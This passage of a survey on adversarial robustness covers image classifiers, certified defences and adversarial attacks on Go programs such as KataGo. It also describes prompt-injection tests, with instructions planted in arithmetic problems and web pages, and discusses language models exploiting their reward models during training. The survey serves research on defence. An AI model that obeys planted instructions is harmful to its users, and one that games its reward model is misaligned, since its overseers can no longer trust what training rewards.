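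Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the record network is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but that ordinary network is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary classifier, which is 99.5% accurate, and found an average gap of 12 points. For the ten most robust networks, the gap was about 6 points. The gap was larger on harder tasks. The ten most robust networks trailed the best ordinary one by 13 points on ImageNet and by 21 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Some of this reflects better architectures in the ordinary classifiers. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap across all the robust CIFAR-10 networks fell from 12 points to under 8.

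Scale also helps on larger photographs. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite an ImageNet network with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples. It reached 71% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, over 10 points higher than earlier networks. Bubeck and Sellke had predicted that a robust ImageNet network would need to be much larger than this one.

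### A scaling law and its ceiling

To find out how far more of the same could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures. They also varied how closely the pictures resembled real ones. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For perfectly realistic pictures, the main formula is

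$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Less realistic pictures raise the last two terms.

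The formula implied that the previous record network was too large for the computing power used to train it, and that a smaller network trained on more images would do better. The team tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters, instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computing power. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The team then used more computing power and set the current record.

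The longer-range forecast is discouraging. With perfectly realistic data, the fitted value of $E$ is 0.48, and the predicted loss is still 0.53 after $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, compared with the somewhat more than $10^{21}$ used to train the record network. The corresponding accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

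That number is a rough extrapolation, by a factor of about a billion, from the largest training run, and it covers only one family of networks and one training method. A second formula that fitted the data about as well gave $E$ as 0.52. But brute force would be impractical even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, because the training run would still need about a million times as much computing as the record did.

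### When the attack changes the picture

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the test itself. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that the record network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, then a leading language model that could also read images, labelled each attacked picture and gave their confidence in the label. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions too.

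The people did about 25% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals. If they had correctly labelled all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

Some of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had created a recognisable object of another class. The rest had become too unclear to identify.

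The published figures allow us to divide up the whole test set.

| Attacked test pictures | Share |
|---|---|
| The network is right | 73.7% |
| The network is wrong, and an average person is right | 15.7% |
| The network is wrong, and so is an average person, but the picture is valid | 3.3% |
| The picture is invalid | 7.3% |

The correct labels of the invalid pictures have changed, so these pictures aren't adversarial examples, and 100% accuracy isn't a sensible target at this budget. That part of the shortfall is inherent in the test, and a smaller budget would shrink it. The large distances that Yang and colleagues measured between sample pictures are falsely reassuring, because much smaller changes were enough to turn some pictures into another class.

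Invalid pictures don't explain why the network does worse than people. On the full set, the network scores 73.7% and people score 90.5%, a gap of 16.8 points. With the invalid pictures removed, the scores rise to 79.5% and 96.5%, and the gap is still 17.0 points. People can read most of the valid pictures that the network gets wrong, so those pictures still contain the information needed to classify them, and we can't call this part of the gap inherent in the task.

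If the scaling law is right, adversarial training of current networks would reach human-level robustness with unlimited data and computing. With any realistic amount of computing, it still falls short. This is a limit of efficiency rather than a fixed barrier, and a better algorithm or architecture could remove it.

The close match between the predicted plateau and human accuracy warrants caution because the study had only three human participants, all from the research team, and its attacks targeted the network. An attack designed for people would probably lower human accuracy. The ceiling may also fall as networks approach it. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often, so the share of invalid pictures may rise as networks improve.

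### Robust to one attack, open to the next

All these figures are for one type of attack, which changes many pixel values slightly. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) let the attacker choose between this attack and a second one for each picture. Against the first attack alone, an adversarially trained network had 71.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, half the usual one. In one version of the test, the second attack could change a few pixel values by a large amount, as long as the total change stayed within a limit. In the other, it rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels.

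| Robust accuracy | Second attack: a few large changes | Second attack: rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on small changes only, attacker chooses | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Trained on both, attacker chooses | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Trained on both, attacker blends the two | 58.0% | 56.0% |

Training on both attacks recovers most of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. If robustness to one attack didn't interfere with robustness to the other, the networks could have reached 66.2% and 71.0% accuracy when the attacker chooses which attack to use. Combining a weaker rotation with smaller pixel changes lowers accuracy by a further 10 points, even for a network trained on both attacks.

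Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable on the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones. A classifier that relies on the reliable feature withstands a change of 0.06 to every feature, but an attacker who can change a single feature by 2 can flip the reliable one from $+1$ to $-1$. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands that single change, because their sum is typically about 300, but not the small change to every feature.

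Any classifier, however sophisticated, is wrong at least half the time on average across two attacks. The first attack flips the first feature of an input from the positive class. The second shifts all the weak features of an input from the negative class upwards by 0.06. The two results follow exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell from the input which class it came from.

Tramèr and Boneh say that results on such simple tasks may not carry over to real data. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures even when trained on both attacks, so more data might reduce the conflict, as it did for a single attack. A harder problem is that the defender has to list the attacks in advance, and the computation needed for this kind of training grows in proportion to the number of attacks listed.

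### Language models under attack

Nobody can list every possible attack on a language model, because an attacker can type almost anything. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants.

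Scale alone is an unreliable defence. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked two families of models, ranging from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. For models without adversarial training, the effect of size varied by task. In classifying film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

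With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, and their robustness often carried over better to a new kind of attack. But each example took so much more computing to process in a larger model that smaller models reached the same level with less computing overall.

Howe and colleagues then asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing. They measured how much computing an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender trains for longer. Roughly,

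$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s},$$

and $s$ was below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. When both sides double their computing, attacks succeed more often.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, though this extrapolates from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The exponent also doesn't reflect the advantage defenders get from running adversarial training only once, while an attacker who tailors an attack to each input, as in these experiments, has to spend compute on every input.

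More recent tests of large models are less systematic. All four models in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests came from major developers, but only two withstood the attacks, so the difference probably had more to do with safeguards than with scale.

### More thinking at run time

A defender can also use more computing power when the model answers. Zaremba and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in text before answering. They gave the models more time to reason, but did not adversarially train them for the test tasks and, in most tests, did not warn them about attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring text an attacker had planted. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

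On many of these tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. It rose again when the attacker put in more effort, but the extra reasoning worked even against attacks that the defender hadn't anticipated. Extra reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually reduces it. In a few settings, a small amount of extra reasoning initially made attacks more successful, perhaps because the model needs some reasoning to carry out the attacker's request.

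Extra reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. Attackers could often word a request so that it was unclear whether answering broke the rules, and human judges also disagreed about such cases. As with the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures, part of the measured failure comes from cases with no clear right answer, because more computing can help a model apply a rule but can't settle what an ambiguous rule means.

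The benefit of more reasoning depends on whether attackers can see the reasoning. Wu and Xiang (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also become more robust with more reasoning if it stays hidden, but consistently less robust if attackers have access to it.

Extra computation at run time doesn't replace robust training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, and so helps already robust models most. If so, a developer who skips adversarial training also gains less from extra reasoning.

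### Is poor robustness just slow learning?

Some AI safety researchers think that imperfect robustness matters less than these results suggest, at least during training. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements. The language model in effect attacks the reward model, because any answer that earns an undeserved high score gets reinforced. But people keep judging new answers, so they will see the bad ones and correct the scores. A fragile reward model needs more rounds of correction, which makes poor robustness a form of poor sample efficiency. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so scale should reduce the problem.

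Also, the reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current language model is likely to give, and developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from where it started. Howe and colleagues' results partly support the argument, since larger models needed fewer examples in adversarial training.

Sceptics reply that much depends on how many corrections are needed. A modest number may be enough if each one fixes a whole class of errors, but if people have to correct most errors one by one, the number could grow exponentially, and developers might as well do without the reward model. Explicit adversarial training has left models vulnerable at every scale tried, and it isn't obvious why corrections made as a by-product of ordinary training should do better. The human judges also have to be hard to fool.

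The argument is strongest when the developer controls the attacker, as in this kind of training, because the developer can pause the language model, collect more judgements and continue. An outside attacker won't wait for the next round of corrections and needs only one success, so slow learning leaves a released model exposed until it is corrected.

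## Can another architecture, optimiser or search method avoid the problem?

Changing the architecture, optimiser or search method has made networks robust only where the change forces them to do well in the worst case. Evolving a network's design, making it sparser or copying features of the eye has achieved little by itself. Some networks have a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but it covers smaller changes, or fewer images, than adversarially trained networks seem to handle in tests.

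### Evolving networks instead of designing them

Neuroevolution designs networks by a process modelled on natural selection. A computer makes random changes to a network's design, trains and scores each variant, and keeps the best as parents of the next generation. If human design habits caused fragility, evolved networks might avoid it.

Networks designed by evolutionary search don't avoid the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) attacked five evolved CIFAR-10 networks and one designed by hand. The evolutionary searches had selected for accuracy and, in some cases, low compute use. All six networks were at least 93.7% accurate on clean images. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, a one-step attack reduced their accuracy to between 16% and 55%, and a 50-step attack reduced it to 0% for every network.

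One evolved network, DENSER, kept 18.1% accuracy when the limit applied to the total length of the change, while the others fell below 1%, and nobody knows why. DENSER's accuracy was still falling as the attack ran for more steps, from 30.8% after ten to 21.8% after a hundred, so a stronger attack might remove the rest. The other evolved networks were at a disadvantage because they rescale each image before the first layer, which makes the attacker's changes about four times larger. With the limit applied after rescaling, they kept 16% to 40% accuracy.

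In March 2026 the same researchers changed what evolution selects for. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, scored each candidate by

$$F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,C\,A}{C+\beta^2A},\qquad \beta=4 .$$

Here $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under attack. The best candidate had $C=0.875$ and $A=0.333$, for a score of 0.80. With the same clean accuracy but an $A$ of 0.02, it would have scored only 0.25. The score therefore drops sharply when $A$ is very low, but once $A$ is moderate, it depends much more on clean accuracy.

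The evolutionary search started from NSGA-Net, an earlier evolved design, and ran for 100 generations with four new candidates in each. Every candidate trained for up to 30 minutes on unaltered images, so any robustness had to come from something other than adversarial training. The score used a one-step attack because a stronger one would have reduced nearly all candidates to zero, leaving no basis for choosing between them. The search still produced inaccurate networks with a high $A$. For example, a network that labels almost every image a cat gets few images right, but it keeps getting those few right under attack. The team had to reject such networks by a separate rule.

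They then trained the best design for longer and compared it with the starting design. The table shows their figures converted into shares of all test images.

| Training and test | NSGA-Net (starting design) | NERO-Net (evolved design) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary training, one-step attack | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Ordinary training, 20-step attack | 0.0% | 0.1% |
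| Adversarial training, no attack | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Adversarial training, attack with a limit on total length | 51.6% | 59.7% |

Architecture itself affects robustness, but without adversarial training the effect is small, and which design is better depends on the attack. The comparison after adversarial training is slightly unfair to the evolved design, which has eight times as many parameters and may have needed a different training schedule.

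The two studies suggest that the selection criterion matters more than the search method. When evolutionary search selected for accuracy alone, it produced networks with the same fragility as those designed by people. When it selected for surviving a one-step attack, the networks became somewhat more robust, but only against one-step attacks. Adversarial training against a one-step attack fails in the same way. Selecting against a stronger attack would work only if some candidates could survive it, which probably means running adversarial training inside the evolutionary loop, with several times as much computation.

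Both studies still used gradient descent to set the weights. Evolutionary search could set them instead, as could learning rules modelled on the brain, in which each connection adjusts to signals from its immediate neighbours. These methods would have a different implicit bias, which can matter a great deal, as the results with the modified activation function on clustered data showed. But there is no particular reason to expect a method that still minimises average error on ordinary images to find robust weights.

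### Are dense networks to blame?

Some people trace the problem to hardware. Graphics chips work fastest on dense networks, in which most connections and units are in use at once, so developers had little reason to build sparse ones, in which most connections or activations are zero. Activity in the brain is sparse. Advocates argue that sparsity compresses the input and filters out noise, and so could make a network about as robust as biological vision.

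The weak point in the case for sparsity is the inference from resisting random noise to resisting attacks. Ordinary networks already filter out random noise quite well, yet they fail under much smaller changes chosen by an attacker. Critics add that the experiments supporting sparsity often lack adaptive attacks and show only slight gains even against weak attacks. Engineers also routinely remove connections from trained networks to save memory, with little other benefit. Graphics chips can run some kinds of sparse network quickly, so hardware can't be the only reason dense networks dominate.

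Other evidence is mixed. Robustness seems to need more capacity than accuracy does, and rarely active features encourage the tight packing that Gorton and Lewis linked to vulnerability. But attacked images activate many more features than clean ones, so a strict cap on active features would at least force the attacker to look for a harmful combination within the cap.

### A defence modelled on the eye

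Human eyes constantly make tiny, involuntary movements, so the brain never judges an object from one still frame. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a classifier on this idea. It receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and small changes in contrast and colour applied to each version.

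The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, a classifier attached to an earlier layer often still labels it a dog. They therefore combined the predictions from several layers. One layer with badly wrong scores could dominate an average, so they used a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class across the layers.

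Without any adversarial training, the classifier reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, close to the record. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target class was "cat". Robust networks usually have this property, so it seemed to be independent evidence of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original test was strong enough. They altered the classifier so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found only 60% of these examples because the defence's random changes and voting rule masked the gradient. The team then trained the defence with the published code and built an adaptive attack in stages, testing it on 100 images.

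| Attack, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Basic attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Every technique in the table already existed. AutoAttack, the basis of most figures in the previous section, had overstated this network's robustness by about 50 percentage points because its fixed set of attacks doesn't adapt to the defence. Recognisable changes also turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, since a fragile network can have them too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 78% for a version with some adversarial training, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't test it because it hadn't been released.

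Fort found an error in the first version of the attackers' report. Each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be ten times the limit. The corrected attack saves its images, and a separate program checks their accuracy against the original data. The defence still failed, though its 11% accuracy under attack is more than an ordinary network keeps.

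### A guarantee from random noise

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer, although that answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at that size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound.

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the top class wins a share $p_A$ of the copies, and the runner-up gets $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer can't change until the image has moved at least

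$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into standard deviations, as before.

For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and 10% "cat". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, $R$ is 0.64. An attacker could change 1,000 values by five brightness levels each without changing the answer from "dog".

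In the proof, the worst classifier that fits these shares puts all its "cat" answers beyond a flat boundary, which lies 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, from the image in the direction of the attack. An attacker who moves the image by 0.64 reaches the boundary, and half of the noisy copies then fall on each side. If the errors are arranged any other way, the attacker needs at least as large a change to produce an even split. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 28, more than forty times the certified change.

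The exact shares are unknown, so the classifier must estimate them by sampling. If all 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "dog", we can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 99.3%, which gives a certified length of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, all "dog", the certified length rises only to 1.9. Smoothing is slow because it has to classify many copies of each input, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

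The base classifier also has to work on very noisy images. Newer versions use an image generator to remove the noise first, so they can use an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested this approach on ImageNet with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean photographs. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

### A guarantee from the architecture

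Another kind of certificate takes only one run of the network. It needs a network whose Lipschitz constant $L$, the limit on how fast its scores can change, is known. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified length as

$$R=\frac{\text{top score}-\text{second score}}{L\sqrt2}.$$

If $L$ is 1 and the scores are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", $R$ is 0.5/1.41, or 0.35. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers the "dog" score by 0.25 and raises the "cat" score by 0.25. That moves the scores by a distance of 0.35, so an attacker must move the input at least as far.

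A big lead guarantees little robustness if $L$ is unknown or large. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of two networks around one CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary network, the right label leads by 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erases the lead. In a network with $L=1$, the prediction can be certified against any change of length up to 0.24.

Designers control $L$ layer by layer, because the constant for the whole network is at most the product of the constants for its layers. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the bound is about a million and the certificate is useless. Most designs therefore keep the network's constant to at most 1 by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Ordinary gradient steps would make these matrices non-orthogonal, so the optimiser in Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), *LipNeXt*, moves only within the set of orthogonal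 matrices. The network combines neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its channels one position sideways, up or down.

LipNeXt set new records in January 2026. The limits in the table are on the total length of the change.

| Images | Limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
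| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These limits are small. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about two thirds of a brightness level, and one of 108/255 by about two levels, compared with eight in the usual test. In 2019, smoothing already certified 37% of ImageNet images at a length of 1, though only with high probability and after many runs per image. Making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0%. More data also helps, but Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added only about five points.

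### What a guarantee costs

Many researchers train networks with interval bounds for the usual attack budget, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. This method replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker can reach and carries these ranges through the network. If the lowest possible score for "dog" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can change the answer. The ranges quickly become too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if $x$ can vary by 0.03 either way, $x-x$ is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows it to vary by 0.06 either way.

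*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists an interval-trained CIFAR-10 network with 48.9% clean and 35.3% certified accuracy. Even the adversarially trained network of 2017 did better, with 87% clean accuracy and 44% under attack. Actual attacks left the interval-trained network with 35.4% accuracy, so the certificate underestimates its robustness by at most 0.1 percentage points. The network is less accurate because training forces it to be simple enough for a proof.

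A guarantee against image changes measured one way may also offer little protection against changes measured another way. In the same comparison, a Lipschitz-bounded network was certified robust on 70.6% of images for changes with a total length of up to 36/255, but its accuracy was only 21.0% under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

Certifying an adversarially trained network afterwards would avoid this drawback, but exact verification can take time exponential in the network's size. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) instead trained certifiable networks to imitate the internal features of adversarially trained ones. This improved the balance between clean and certified accuracy, though certifiable networks remain well behind. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found no single best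 method at 8/255. Plain interval training still led when clean accuracy was the priority, but newer methods led when the priority was certified accuracy.

The program also has to compute what the proof assumes. A common way of calculating $L$ approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certificate too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws of this general kind in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a length of 1.58, although attacks within that length succeeded.

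Lipschitz certificates don't yet extend to the most capable systems. Language models rely on attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another, so no fixed $L$ holds for every input. Researchers have built substitutes for these layers that have a bounded constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built around attention) with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. Switching to transformers doesn't bring robustness by itself either, since a Go program built on one also lost to a trained attacker.

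## Why did self-play not make superhuman Go programs robust?

A program that learns by self-play trains against copies of itself, so every training game has an opponent playing to win. Ordinary image classifiers are trained without an opponent. Yet trained adversaries, and people who know the technique, can lead the best Go programs into blunders that an amateur would avoid. This is most likely because a copy has the same blind spots as the original and so never exploits them. The way neural networks generalise probably also contributes.

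### Why Go is a favourable test

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues explain why robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most other settings. The game is adversarial by design. An attacker has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, whereas someone altering a small photograph to fool a classifier can choose from an astronomical number of versions. Robustness also needn't reduce accuracy, as it does on the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, because a strategy that guarantees the best possible result against the strongest opponent guarantees at least that result against any other.

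The programs are also much stronger than people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). In the deciding game, KataGo had 20 seconds for each move, while Shin had five hours. Even so, most experts had expected him to lose the match.

### Self-play and perfect play

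KataGo's network takes a board position, suggests promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then tries out sequences of these moves and applies the network to the positions they lead to. The search corrects some of the network's misjudgements, so the two together play better than the network alone. KataGo plays against itself in this way, and training teaches the network to predict the search's moves and who won. The better network then improves the search, and the cycle repeats. The number of positions the search examines before choosing a move is roughly its number of visits, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits a move.

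David Wu, who created KataGo, explains its name in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A kata is a sequence of movements that a martial artist practises alone.

Ideally, this practice would lead to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a game where one side's win is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is sure of a certain average result, whoever the opponent is. Exploitability measures how far a player $\pi$ falls short of that:

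$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\,u(\pi',\pi)-v .$$

Here $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the share of games that an opponent $\pi'$ wins against $\pi$, and $v$ is the share it would win if both played perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often and there are no draws, $v$ is one half. An opponent that wins 97% of games therefore shows an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. Nobody can calculate the exact exploitability in a game with about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and a trained adversary gives only a lower bound.

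A program wins half of its games against itself however weakly it plays, so those results don't measure how exploitable it is. Mathematicians have proved that some idealised forms of self-play reach a Nash equilibrium, but simpler forms can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always switches to whatever beats its last choice goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If it instead plays the best reply to the average of all its earlier choices, that average approaches one third of each, a mix no opponent can exploit.

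Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such circles become rarer in games like Go as players improve. If so, a program as strong as KataGo should rarely lose to a weak player.

### How the cyclic attack works

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary much as KataGo was trained, but against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients.

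An untrained adversary loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The adversary therefore trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions as it began to win, and finally against KataGo with more and more search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after 0.13% as much training computation as KataGo. The team then blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. Repeating the training against this patched version produced a much more serious attack.

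The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the new attack. The adversary builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside, so that they form a ring with enemy stones on both sides. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

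With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games to this cyclic attack. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. More search at run time makes KataGo more robust, just as more reasoning makes language models more robust, but the improvement is far too slow for extra search to be a practical defence.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, even though cycles like this were expected to disappear at high levels of skill.

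An expert player on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, all leading Go programs. People who understood the attack could apply it to a new opponent much more reliably than the network that discovered it. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

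### Three defences and new adversaries

Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against the weakness and trained new adversaries against each. They asked how much computation an adversary needs, because anyone can beat a program half the time by training an equally good one. They also asked whether each program was "human-robust". A program fails this test if an all-knowing observer could pick moments in its games when a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would reliably do much better. Every defended program failed this test, because an amateur can find the right reply to these attacks almost every time.

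The table gives the main results. The adversaries used 600 visits per move. The last column includes the computation used to train the earlier networks that each side started from.

| Program attacked | Adversary's win rate (program's visits per move) | Adversary's training computation as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 10% |
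| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Same network, another adversary | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Same network, adversary trained separately | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Transformer program | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

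From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Wu later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

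But new adversaries still beat KataGo, and one did so without a ring of stones. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones in an exchange that normally lets a player take one stone back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary had arranged the board so that the recapture would repeat one. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks each move the rule forbids. A person would not have offered the stones. This "gift" attack works less well when KataGo searches more, but it shows that KataGo's weaknesses aren't limited to cyclic groups.

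In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an adversary from 2023, and it beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring. By their figures, the retraining took about 290 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics chip), while KataGo's training between the December and May networks took about 8,000. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical, but this result does not support that.

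The team next trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that adversary. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary in turn, and the final version beat all the earlier ones. Neither side forgot what it had learned, as would happen if they were cycling through the same strategies. But the last adversary, which was trained for longer than the others, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. All the adversaries used cyclic attacks, which differed in details such as the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People barely notice these differences and find the attacks equally easy to stop, but what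 KataGo learned from one version did not carry over reliably to the next.

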